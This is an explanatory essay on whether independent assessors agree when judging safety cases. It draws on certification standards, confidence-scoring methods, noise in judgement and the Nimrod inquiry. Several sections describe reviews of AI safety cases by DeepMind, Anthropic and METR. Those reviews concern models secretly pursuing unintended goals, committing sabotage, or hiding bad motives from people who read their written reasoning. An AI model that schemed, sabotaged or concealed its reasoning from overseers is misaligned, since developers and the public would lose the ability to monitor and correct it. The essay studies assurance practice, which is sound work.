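Assessors eventually have to accept or reject the whole safety case, whatever they think of individual hazards and flaws. The obvious way to test whether they agree is to have several assessors judge the same complete safety case separately, then compare their verdicts. Published studies of this kind seem to be extremely rare, if any exist. This is the biggest gap in the evidence, because whether a system goes into use depends on the verdict.

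*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) suggests a similar experiment for future research. People would apply the same assessment method to the same argument, and researchers would see whether they got similar results. The paper also mentions that real cases are hard to study because organisations generally keep their safety arguments confidential.

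Another obstacle is the amount of work involved. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes six reviewers who each spent about a day a week for three months on one safety case. That is about four months of full-time work for one person, so ten independent teams would together need more than three years of full-time work.

The six reviewers first read the safety case separately and noted their concerns. They then worked together and published a joint assessment, which does not show how far their separate verdicts would have differed. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It did not define severe harm, so the reviewers defined it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Another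 team could choose a different definition and reach a different verdict from the same evidence.

The definition of severe harm affects which objections succeed. DeepMind claimed that an AI system would need the stealth of a highly skilled human to cause severe harm. The reviewers responded with two accidents that involved no stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital cost it more than $460 million. Only the CrowdStrike accident clearly meets the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, because Knight Capital's loss was less than half their threshold. Both accidents would count under a threshold of $100 million.

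### Evaluators under two certification standards

Certification provides some indirect evidence, because many evaluators apply the same standard to different products. In *Design Dimensions for Software Certification*, Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues (2019) interviewed 18 experts from 14 organisations about two standards. Ten worked with Common Criteria, an international security standard for products such as operating systems and firewalls, and eight worked with DO-178C, the aircraft software standard.

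The interviewees thought that evaluators were much less consistent under Common Criteria. Some reported differences between practices in the United States and Europe, and they found consistency especially difficult to achieve for complex products. Ferreira and colleagues' interviews and reading of the standard suggest several reasons:

- The wording leaves a lot to the evaluator, who has to decide, for example, whether a design is "an accurate and complete instantiation" of the security requirements.
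- Private laboratories do the evaluations and vendors choose between them, so a vendor can look for one that is cheaper, quicker or less thorough.
- The bodies that oversee the laboratories may not see the design evidence. One interviewee with an oversight role said that a sound argument and a wrong one can then look the same.

The people responsible for Common Criteria have responded by giving evaluators less to interpret. One policymaker said they had decided against source code reviews partly because these gave them "no sense of consistency". They instead use Protection Profiles more, which set out the security requirements for one type of product and, increasingly, the tests too. The United States now accepts an evaluation only if the product claims strict conformance with an approved profile.

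Interviewees were much more positive about DO-178C. One saw evaluators in different countries "as doing the same things". Its evaluators check fairly concrete matters, such as whether the tests have run every part of the code and whether each part corresponds to a requirement. They also have position papers on how to treat particular technologies, yearly meetings with evaluators from other countries, and continuous training.

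These are the interviewees' impressions, and Ferreira and colleagues did not compare two evaluations of the same product. Five of the eight DO-178C interviewees were developers, including the one who saw evaluators doing the same things. Half of the Common Criteria interviewees were evaluators, who may know more about how their colleagues differ. The difference between the standards could therefore partly reflect who was interviewed.

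If the contrast is real, it also concerns a narrower question than whether a system is safe. Two evaluators can agree that the tests cover all the code without agreeing that this makes an aircraft safe. Ferreira and colleagues quote one expert who called belief in the effectiveness of DO-178C and similar standards "superstition, not science or engineering". Dropping source code reviews may have made laboratories agree more often but also more likely to miss flaws visible only in the code. A regulator who asks for a safety argument can't simplify assessment as much, because each developer writes its own argument and the assessor has to judge whether it works.

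### Two reviews of one AI risk report

AI developers have recently begun to publish safety arguments with outside reviews. In October 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) with two reviews. It is one of the few public examples of two teams judging the same argument. The report focuses on Claude Opus 4 and puts the risk of sabotage at very low but not completely negligible. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

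Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing team wrote one review, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, wrote the other. According to Bowman and colleagues, both teams endorsed the assessment of the risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. The report's lead author likewise recalls in a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, that both teams accepted the conclusion, though the internal team disagreed with some of the framing and METR with some details.

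This agreement counts for less because the two reviews were not independent. METR had a draft of the internal review while writing its own, and both teams went through several rounds of revision with the report's authors. The conclusion was also easy to accept. In *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, an outside reader did not find it surprising and was not worried that the Claude models of the time could cause a catastrophe. If almost any assessor would have accepted the conclusion, two acceptances are weak evidence of how the same teams would judge a more dangerous model. The same reader thought the report combined its evidence so imprecisely that it left plenty of room to disagree.

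The report also changed while the reviewers were assessing it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists 9 minor and 3 significant issues, down from 17 minor and 6 significant ones in an earlier version. Between the two versions, Anthropic dealt with many of the objections and METR added some new ones.

A question from METR led Anthropic to revise parts of the report. Claude Opus 4 can write out its reasoning before it answers, and people can read this text for signs of bad intentions. That works less well if training has discouraged the model from writing such things down. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible.

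This was a good result for the review, but it makes verdicts harder to compare, because an assessor who joined in August would have judged a different argument from one who joined in October. To test agreement properly, every assessor would need to judge the same version of the document and have the same access to the people behind it.

METR rated whether Anthropic had presented the evidence for each major claim adequately, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with it. These three ratings did not always match. For example, Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR "mostly" agreed, but thought that hiding a bad motive might be a simple task that required no written reasoning. It still accepted that the overall risk was low.

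Even the overall verdict is slightly ambiguous. METR calls the risk of catastrophic sabotage "low" in its summary but "very low" in the main text of its review. Anyone comparing METR's verdict with another would first have to decide whether the two ratings mean the same thing.

### A conclusion METR accepted and an argument it did not

METR distinguished the conclusion from the argument more clearly in its later reviews. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. But it found several supporting claims weak, and said it would have been less confident if people had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

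The split was sharper two months later. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concerns the danger that an AI model could do scientific research without people and so bring about a catastrophe. Anthropic's argument, slightly simplified, had four steps:

1. Anthropic surveyed 16 of its staff. None believed that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with modest improvements to the tools around it.
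2. Opus 4.6 is therefore not close to automating AI research.
3. AI research is an early indicator for other fields, so Opus 4.6 is not close to automating those either.
4. The risk of a catastrophe from this model automating research in any field is therefore very low.

METR objected to the survey most of all. The lowest answer available on the key question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each put the chance at 45% would have chosen the same answer as sixteen who put it at one in a thousand. A 45% chance is not very low, so the survey could not support the conclusion even if every answer was sincere and well informed.

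METR also doubted how well informed the answers were. It had found in earlier research on software developers that people are poor at judging how AI affects their own work. The survey's wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers, since the questions in the key table were about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

Five of the 16 people initially chose something other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. But Anthropic followed up only the answers that implied more risk, so any corrections could only lower the apparent risk.

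The later steps had gaps as well. METR thought AI research is probably an early indicator for other fields, but it wanted an explicit argument. It also pointed out that a model could be dangerous without automating research completely. If AI systems did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously.

METR nevertheless agreed with the final claim. Its ratings of the main steps were:

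| Claim | Reasoning | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, the point of automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research in any field is very low | Significant issues | Agree |

In the middle row, METR accepted the conclusion but was unsure about the step meant to lead to it, because it had relied on other evidence. METR had tested the model's abilities itself, and the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of science. Anthropic had also privately shared further evidence, which METR found useful but not sufficient. With only the evidence in the report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

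METR therefore reached two verdicts on the same document. It agreed with Anthropic on whether the risk was very low, but not on whether the argument was adequate. A study that recorded only "accept" or "reject" would have to specify which question assessors should answer, or two assessors with identical opinions could give opposite answers.

METR's scale for flaws partly mixes the two questions. METR calls an issue critical if it is severe enough to make METR significantly disagree with the report's key conclusion. Outside evidence had already persuaded METR that the conclusion was right, so it found no critical issues in an argument it considered inadequate. Without that evidence, METR would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information and, if the answers were not good enough, called some of the issues critical. An assessor who knew less about the model could therefore have the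 same opinion of the reasoning but rate its flaws as more serious.

The outside evidence also came late. A verdict is most useful before a model's release, when nobody can know how the first months of public use will go. METR's agreement covers only Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models. For a stronger model, an assessor would need either a better argument or some other source of confidence.

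METR published two versions of the May review, one of the report as it stood on 27 April and one that allowed for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. In the original, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. One of the five people Anthropic contacted never directly said that the model was unlikely to meet the threshold. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer. METR removed this objection from the updated review, along with a minor one that Anthropic's description of the tools omitted the word "modest".

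These corrections led METR to raise its rating of how Anthropic had presented the evidence, from a significant issue to sufficient. METR did not change its view of the reasoning or its verdict, because describing a weak survey more accurately does not make the survey stronger. Comparing the number of issues in the two versions would show progress, even though the argument was still inadequate for the same reasons.

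Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of the May review, but it did not use that right and removed nothing from the text. If developers did veto reviews, the published ones would make assessors seem to agree with developers more often than they do.

### Turning many judgements into one number

An assessor who accepts a safety argument may be nearly certain or barely persuaded. Some researchers therefore ask assessors how confident they are in each part of the argument, and then calculate the confidence in the top claim from their answers.

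Suppose an assessor of the infusion pump is 95% confident that the drug cannot flow freely, 98% confident that the pump does not run fast and 90% confident that nobody can program a harmful dose. If the doubts are independent of each other, the confidence that all three sub-claims hold is their product:

0.95 × 0.98 × 0.90 = 0.84

A more cautious method adds up the doubts and subtracts them from 1:

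1 − (0.05 + 0.02 + 0.10) = 0.83

This is the lowest value that the three figures allow, so it holds even if the doubts are not independent. The pump's argument also depends on the assumption that the hazard analysis found every credible cause of an overdose. If the assessor is 90% confident in that assumption, the two results fall to 0.75 and 0.73.

Long arguments need extremely high confidence in every part. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied both methods to a small fragment of an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. The fragment had only seven components, but each needed a confidence of about 99.3% for the whole to reach 95%. Some of the claims were predictions about people, such as whether a company would take its AI system offline within a day of discovering that it was no longer safe, and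 it is hard to see how anyone could be 99.3% sure of that.

The multiplication also turns small disagreements into large ones. The following table compares an assessor who is 99% confident in every component with one who is 95% confident, assuming that the components are independent and the argument needs all of them:

| Components | 99% confident in each | 95% confident in each |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 93% | 70% |
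| 20 | 82% | 36% |
| 50 | 61% | 8% |

Few people could explain what makes them 99% sure of something instead of 95%. Yet if an argument has 50 components, an assessor who is 99% sure of each would think the argument probably holds, while one who is 95% sure of each would be almost sure it fails. Barrett and colleagues note that the results might improve if several different lines of argument supported the same claim. Two independent lines that each deserve 90% confidence would together give 99%, because both would have to fail.

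Assessors also need to agree on what the number describes. Barrett and colleagues define it as the probability that the argument adequately supports the claim. They compare it to a weather forecaster who predicts a sunny day and is right 19 times out of 20, where the 95% describes how reliable the forecasts are. An assessor in METR's position in May 2026 could give the conclusion a high probability and the argument a low one. If two assessors shared that view but one reported the first number and the other the second, they would seem to disagree.

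Barrett and colleagues suggest replacing human experts with a language model to make the probabilities more reproducible. They gave 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini roles such as economist or policy analyst. Each copy estimated a probability, saw a summary of the others' answers and estimated again, for up to five rounds. This is a version of the Delphi method, which researchers have long used to bring human experts closer to a consensus.

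Barrett and colleagues tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that already had answers. On these questions, the panel's probabilities matched how often events happened more closely than the site's human forecasts did. The panel also tended to be wrong more often when its members disagreed more, although this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053). If the result holds up, disagreement could be a sign that an estimate is unreliable.

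However, 50 copies of one model are not independent assessors, because they have the same training and may share the same mistakes. They can therefore give the same answer repeatedly without being accurate. How much they disagree also depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's answers are. Barrett and colleagues set it high to encourage different opinions. Good results on Metaculus also may not apply to safety arguments, because forecasting questions eventually have an answer and many claims in a safety argument never get one.

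### Attempts to reproduce published methods

Most methods for calculating confidence are more elaborate than multiplication. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 of them, which mainly use Bayesian networks or Dempster–Shafer theory. In a Bayesian network, the analyst specifies how the probability of each claim depends on the probabilities of the claims and evidence below it. Dempster–Shafer theory represents belief, disbelief and uncertainty separately, so a lack of evidence for a claim does not count as evidence against it.

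Graydon and Holloway reproduced the published worked examples for 10 of the 12 methods, and the papers on the other two contained no example they could replicate. (*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* describes this as "minimal success", which is not what Graydon and Holloway report.) The arithmetic was therefore mostly reproducible when the inputs stayed the same. But Graydon and Holloway also found that changing the inputs or the argument could produce implausible results for nine of the methods.

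In one test, Graydon and Holloway used an argument with 21 hazards, each with its own evidence. The method gave the top claim a score of 0.80. They then supposed that the evidence for one hazard had turned out very badly, lowering that hazard's score from 0.80 to 0.05. Because the evidence about the other hazards was good, the top claim's score fell only to 0.77, and the method still rated the argument acceptable.

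They then described 19 of the hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what was known about it. The score fell from 0.77 to 0.08, and the argument became unacceptable. How finely to divide hazards is largely a matter of choice, as the auditors of the two defence contractors found when they had to match "human error" with three more specific entries. With this method, two assessors who agreed on every fact could reach opposite verdicts because one divided the hazards more finely.

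Other methods had different problems:

- One assigned 90% confidence to the claim that a system was safe when the analyst was almost certain that the hazard analysis was complete, and 86% when the analyst was almost certain that it was not.
- One asked whether there was information about the competence of the people who compiled the hazard list. Records showing that they were hopelessly incompetent would count as a yes.
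- One considered the frequency and severity of failures separately. It gave the same result whether the worst failure was the rarest or the most common.

Nobody had shown that any of these methods worked well in ordinary cases, although a method that fails in extreme cases still could, and Graydon and Holloway do not claim that the underlying mathematics is wrong. In one survey, 21 safety experts had seen a presentation about one method, but no comparison of its results with correct answers. Thirteen agreed that the method would make assessments more accurate, and the other eight were neutral.

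The best experiment that Graydon and Holloway found was by Cyra and Górski, whose method uses a five-point scale of confidence. They asked 31 master's students to judge how strongly various premises supported a conclusion, and to repeat the judgements later. A student's two answers typically differed by 0.62 to 1.03 points, depending on the type of argument. A student's answer typically differed from the method's by 0.66 to 1.10 points. The method therefore matched a student's judgement about as well as the student's own second attempt did.

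That is more encouraging for the method than for the judgements. If people's ratings often change by about a point on a five-point scale when they repeat an assessment, two people's ratings will probably differ by at least as much. Cyra and Górski had also used the students' answers to set the method's parameters, which makes a close match more likely, and even a close match would not show that the students were right.

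Even two assessors who calculated the same confidence might not reach the same verdict. Few of the papers that Graydon and Holloway examined explain how to turn a confidence figure into a decision. One assessor could regard 80% as enough and another as far too low, and neither would be misusing the method.

### What practitioners use and why numbers may still help

People who work on real assurance cases seem to rarely use these calculations. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* reports interviews with 19 practitioners recruited through the researchers' professional networks. Their most common ways of assessing confidence were peer review, looking for defeaters and comparing the case with a checklist. They preferred qualitative methods and had concerns about quantitative ones. They also mentioned the extra work, the lack of guidance and the subjectivity of the results.

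The extra work can be considerable. Graydon and Holloway describe one method in which the analyst must provide nine probabilities, plus a table of more probabilities, for every step of reasoning. Another requires a separate argument with at least 51 elements for each piece of evidence. A full safety case might have thousands of steps and pieces of evidence.

A simpler measure is the number of defeaters that the developer has answered. If reviewers raised 40 and the developer answered 38, the score is 38 out of 40. This is easy to calculate, but scores from different reviews are hard to compare. A reviewer who raised only five easy defeaters might report 5 out of 5, although the argument that scored 38 out of 40 was examined much more thoroughly. Researchers also disagree about whether answering a defeater should raise confidence in the argument. Some think it only restores the confidence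 that the doubt had removed. Others think an argument that has survived a serious challenge deserves more confidence than one that nobody has challenged.

Asking assessors for numbers may still be worthwhile, even if nobody trusts the final result. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to quantify confidence but thought the attempt could improve a safety case. Two of the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case used probabilities to judge how much the evidence supported the claims. They found that this made them look at the evidence from different angles, although the figures themselves were not directly useful.

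Numbers can also reveal disagreements that a shared verdict conceals. Suppose two assessors both have doubts about the pump's argument but decide to accept it:

| Sub-claim | Assessor A | Assessor B |
|---|---|---|
| Free flow | 99% | 80% |
| Running fast | 99% | 99% |
| Programming | 80% | 99% |
| All three, if independent | 78% | 78% |

Assessors A and B reach the same verdict with the same overall confidence, but A is worried about programming and B about free flow. One of them may have noticed something the other missed, such as a nurse entering the wrong drug concentration. They need the separate figures to see what to discuss, because the combined figure doesn't show where they differ.

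Graydon and Holloway warn that numbers can look more precise than they are, so a decision-maker may trust them too much. That danger is greatest with a single figure for the whole argument. Assessors could avoid much of it by comparing their figures for each part without combining them. For similar reasons, METR suggested that Anthropic's survey let staff enter any percentage, or at least add an option for a chance below 1%. Without either change, someone who thought there was a 45% chance that the model could replace a researcher would give the same answer as a colleague who thought it almost impossible.

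## What disagreement shows about whether a correct answer exists

Experts disagree about hazards, ratings, flaws and degrees of confidence. A sceptic could conclude that there is nothing for them to be right about. The sceptic's argument has two premises:

1. Competent assessors who have the same material reach different verdicts.
2. If a correct verdict existed, competent assessors with the same material would converge on it.

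If both are true, no correct verdict exists. The logic is sound, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

The first premise has less support than it seems to. Hardly anyone has compared separate verdicts on the same complete safety case, so the evidence concerns smaller judgements, and in many of those, people had different material in mind. The groups who rated the driverless pod could picture different collisions, and the teams at the ammonia plant assumed different lengths of pipe. But using common figures hardly improved agreement between those teams on the truck's unloading arm, and two experts who scored the same defeaters agreed on one part of the score no more often than chance, so the first premise is probably true of at least some judgements.

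The second premise is false as it stands. Analysts disagreed widely when they predicted how often nuclear operators would fail in the Halden simulator, but researchers then counted how often the crews failed. The analysts disagreed because the question was hard, even though it had an answer.

A sceptic could make the second premise more plausible by saying that assessors would come to agree once they had enough time, had shared everything they knew and had settled what the question meant. But the first premise would then have to be about disagreement that remains after all this, and there is hardly any evidence of how much remains. In the 2006 study of fallacies, discussion resolved most of the differences between the two reviewers' lists. Whether discussion would resolve a disagreement depends largely on what caused it.

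### Five causes, and what each does to the answer

If one assessor accepts the infusion pump's safety argument and another rejects it, one of them may have made a slip, such as reading that engineers tested 600 pumps for free flow when the report lists 60. In that case, rereading the report would resolve the disagreement.

Two assessors may also disagree because they have different information. One may have heard of nurses entering the wrong drug concentration on similar pumps, while the other has not. Both may have reasoned well from what they knew, but an engineer can check whether the software catches the error. The assessors do need to agree on what material counts, because outside knowledge can support a conclusion without making the written argument adequate, as when METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not the argument for it. Disagreement caused by slips or unequal information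 is no reason to doubt that a correct answer exists.

Assessors can also disagree because they have different thresholds for acceptable risk. Suppose both estimate that the pump gives a harmful overdose in one infusion in 50,000. One accepts any rate below one in 10,000, and the other insists on one in 100,000, so they reach opposite verdicts from the same estimate. The top claim, that the pump does not give a patient a harmful overdose of morphine, contains no rate, so the argument doesn't settle which verdict is correct. If the claim specified fewer than one harmful overdose in 10,000 infusions, both would have to accept it on their own estimate.

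They could still argue about whether one in 10,000 is good enough, but that is a question about how much risk patients should bear. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, regard such decisions as socio-political. When nobody can show that a system meets an extremely strict requirement, they would rather people openly relax it than claim more than the technical evidence can prove.

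Assessors can agree on a threshold and still differ in their standard of proof. Suppose the requirement is that the pump's safety clamp fails on fewer than 5% of door openings, which is far too lenient for a real pump but keeps the numbers small. The clamp closed on all 60 pumps in the test. If it failed 5% of the time, the chance of 60 successes in a row would be 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. An assessor who wants 95% confidence can accept this evidence, but one who wants 99% would need 90 pumps without a failure.

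Finally, the assessors may read the claim differently. The argument contains no definition of "harmful", so one may count any overdose that makes a patient unusually drowsy and the other only those that need treatment. They could also differ on whether the pump "gives" an overdose when a nurse has entered the wrong concentration. The assessors are then answering different questions, and their verdicts may not conflict.

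With these last three causes, there is a correct answer only relative to a stated threshold, standard of proof or reading. The sceptic is right to that extent, but 60 successes out of 60 still support a failure rate below 5% with 95% confidence, and an assessor who denies this has made a mistake.

The sceptic has a better case where nobody can write the standard down. For example, there is no formula for how much effort a team must put into its hazard analysis before an assessor may assume that its list of hazards is complete. Two careful people could agree on every stated rule and still weigh the team's effort differently. In such cases there may be a range of defensible verdicts instead of one correct one, although some verdicts would still be outside it.

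### Severity, personal pattern and occasion

One way to narrow down the causes is to look at how assessors' ratings vary. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, discuss judges, doctors and inspectors who give different judgements of the same thing. They distinguish three components:

- Level noise is a difference in overall severity. One judge gives longer sentences than another on average.
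- Pattern noise is a difference in how people respond to particular cases. A judge who is lenient in general may be harsh on fraud.
- Occasion noise is variation within one person. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, gives the example of a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

Judges can disagree widely about the same case. When judges read identical descriptions of crimes, the mean sentence was seven years, but the sentences of two randomly chosen judges differed by more than 3.5 years on average, as Kahneman (2021) recalls in *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’*

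If each assessor rates each argument only once, researchers can see differences in severity but cannot separate pattern from occasion. To do that, they need the same assessors to rate the same arguments again. In this invented example, two assessors score three safety arguments out of 100 and repeat the exercise some months later:

| Argument | A, first | A, second | B, first | B, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
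| Infusion pump | 80 | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| Ventilator | 60 | 70 | 70 | 60 |
| Scanner | 70 | 70 | 60 | 60 |

A averages 70 and B averages 60, so B is 10 points stricter. If that were the only difference, A would be 10 points higher on every argument. In the first round, A is 30 points higher on the pump and 10 points lower on the ventilator, so each gap is 20 points away from the expected 10. Someone with only these ratings might conclude that A and B have very different views of the two devices. When both rounds are averaged, A is 20 points higher on the pump and level with B on the ventilator, so each gap is only 10 points away from the expected value. Half of the apparent pattern therefore came from scores that the assessors did not repeat. Two rounds give only a rough estimate, and a real study would need more arguments and assessors.

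Occasion noise doesn't support the sceptic's case. If an assessor rates the same document differently in March and June without having learned anything new, at least one of the ratings is wrong by the assessor's own standard. Such noise may explain much of the disagreement between assessors in some tasks. The safety practitioners who analysed the Uber collision agreed with each other about as much as they agreed with their own answers from four weeks earlier.

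Assessors with different thresholds or standards of proof would differ in severity, though a strict assessor may just be strict by habit. Pattern noise is harder to interpret. B may know something about pumps that A does not, or may read the claim about the pump differently. Researchers cannot tell which from the scores alone, so they would have to ask for reasons. Repeating a full assessment is unrealistic, because somebody who has spent three months on a safety case will remember the verdict, so short extracts are more suitable for repeat assessments.

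### Three psychiatrists and 360 AI responses

A recent study of mental health advice comes close to the sceptic's conclusion. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses to invented messages, some of them about suicidal thoughts or delusions. The psychiatrists scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy, correctness and severity of potential harm. They spent 90 minutes together discussing the scales and practising, then rated the responses independently, without knowing which model had written each one.

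Agreement among the psychiatrists was poor. The intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist was 0.27 over all the ratings, so only about 27% of the variance came from differences between the responses. Agreement was highest on active listening, at 0.30, and lowest on "boundaries" (how clearly a response states the limits of an AI system), at 0.09.

In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different approaches. Expert A asked first whether a response could hurt someone, and gave the highest ratings on average (4.19). Expert B, who averaged 3.76, cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help. Expert C emphasised cultural context and was the strictest (3.64). Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects coherent clinical frameworks rather than measurement error. They doubt that discussion could resolve it, because at least one expert would have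 to abandon a clinical philosophy and there may be no correct answer to discover.

The ratings for boundaries are an example. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses because C reserved high scores for responses that explicitly reminded the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if a response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. A and C would presumably agree nearly every time on whether a response includes C's reminder, but they disagree about whether it should. A rubric that specified whether the reminder was required would probably have removed much of the disagreement on boundaries, though C might still have thought it was the wrong rubric.

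Some of the statistics are weaker evidence of a clash between frameworks than the paper suggests. For boundaries, C gave a 2 in 96% of the cases where A gave a 4, but C also gave a 2 in 92% of all cases. Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.20, which the paper interprets as one psychiatrist scoring high where the others scored low. But a difference in severity alone can make alpha negative. If A gave every response a 4 and C gave every response a 2, alpha would be close to −1, although neither had ranked any response above another.

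The paper also describes the harm scales inconsistently. In the methods section, 5 is the best score on every factor, but in the results section, a high harm score means more harm. C averaged about 4.75 on each of the two harm factors, the highest of the three psychiatrists. If a high score means more harm, C considered the responses both dangerous and inadequate, which is Jafari and colleagues' interpretation. If 5 is best, C was the strictest psychiatrist about boundaries and the most lenient about harm, and a single outlook is harder to infer from the scores.

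Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so we cannot separate a psychiatrist's stable pattern of judgement from variation between occasions. The psychiatrists clearly differed in severity, and their frameworks plausibly explain this. But some of the remaining variation may come from ratings that the same psychiatrist would have changed a week later. The interviews cannot rule this out, because people can give a coherent account of judgements that were partly haphazard.

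Similar training, a shared rubric and a practice session do not guarantee a shared standard, and this probably holds for safety arguments too. Averaging can then hide the disagreement, so that a 4 from A and a 2 from C become a 3, which matches neither expert's view. The psychiatrists also differed more on responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts than on those about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). If assessors of safety cases do the same, their agreement on low-risk systems would be a poor guide to their agreement on dangerous ones.

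The doubts about whether a correct answer exists apply less well to safety arguments. The psychiatrists judged isolated messages and had to imagine the readers, and the effects of a response might take months to appear. Expert B said "there's no blood test for a good response". The pump's argument, by contrast, specifies the wards and the nurses' training. An assessor can ask the manufacturer for more information, and an engineer can test whether a suspected flaw is real. The study also had only three raters, all trained in the United States.

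### When assessors agree and are wrong

Agreement does not show that assessors have found the right answer. Both hospital teams, for example, left omitted doses off their lists. People with the same training tend to overlook the same things, but even people who work separately can fail on the same problems.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain how this happens with software. Engineers sometimes have several teams write the same program, hoping the versions will fail on different inputs. In experiments this made the software more reliable, but much less than independent failures would have. Part of the reason is that some inputs are difficult for every team.

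The same arithmetic applies to assessors. Suppose that one flaw in five is hard to see, and that each of two assessors misses half of the hard flaws and none of the others. Each then misses 10% of all flaws. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss the same flaw 1% of the time. Because both miss only hard flaws, they both miss 5%, and a regulator who sees two matching reports cannot know about those flaws.

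The Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, is an extreme example of agreement on a bad safety case. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The most likely cause was fuel that overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot duct. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, republished as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes the work on the safety case between 2001 and 2005. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third. The company QinetiQ was the independent adviser.

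BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft. The project team and QinetiQ nevertheless signed off the work, and the project team later rated the fire hazard "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

A study of agreement could have recorded that three organisations reached the same verdict, but that verdict was based on very little assessment. QinetiQ signed off without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The project team did not read them carefully, and BAE Systems gave both organisations the misleading impression that the job was complete. In his 2017 speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave recalls that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. None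 of the staff who flew or maintained the aircraft at its base had helped to write the safety case, and few knew that it existed.

Nimrod is therefore only partly an example of shared blind spots. Three teams that had each read the reports might well have objected to them. But the inquiry also found a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and more reviewers who shared that assumption would have added little protection.

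Assessors can also agree because they all check something easier to judge than adequacy. Haddon-Cave cites evidence to the Ladbroke Grove rail crash inquiry that auditors tended to follow the paper trail and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was good enough. Two such auditors could agree about whether the paperwork was in order without either having judged whether the safety case was adequate.

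### Whether accidents can supply the answer

The people who thought the Nimrod was safe anyway had some evidence in its 30 years of flying. But a clean record can't always settle what assessors disagree about, because how much it shows depends on its length and on the failure rate being claimed.

Engineers call each occasion on which a safety system has to act a demand. If the system fails on a proportion p of demands, and the demands are independent, the chance of no failures in n demands is:

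(1 − p)ⁿ

To support a claim that p is below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, the record must be so long that a system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would get through it without a failure at most 5% of the time:

0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

The claim therefore needs about 30,000 demands without a failure, or about 46,000 for 99% confidence. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table from the international standard IEC 61508 that also gives the 30,000 figure. For the infusion pump's clamp, a demand might be a nurse opening the door with a full bag attached. If this happened 20 times a day in a hospital, reaching 30,000 demands would take about four years, all without a failure.

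One failure does not refute the claim. Even if the clamp's failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 demands, there is a 63% chance of at least one failure in the first 10,000. A record with one failure can still support the claim if it covers about 47,400 demands instead of 30,000. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, give similar figures for a nuclear reactor's protection system whose failure rate had to be below 1 in 1,000 demands. For 99% confidence, the utility would need 4,603 demands with no failures or 6,636 with one.

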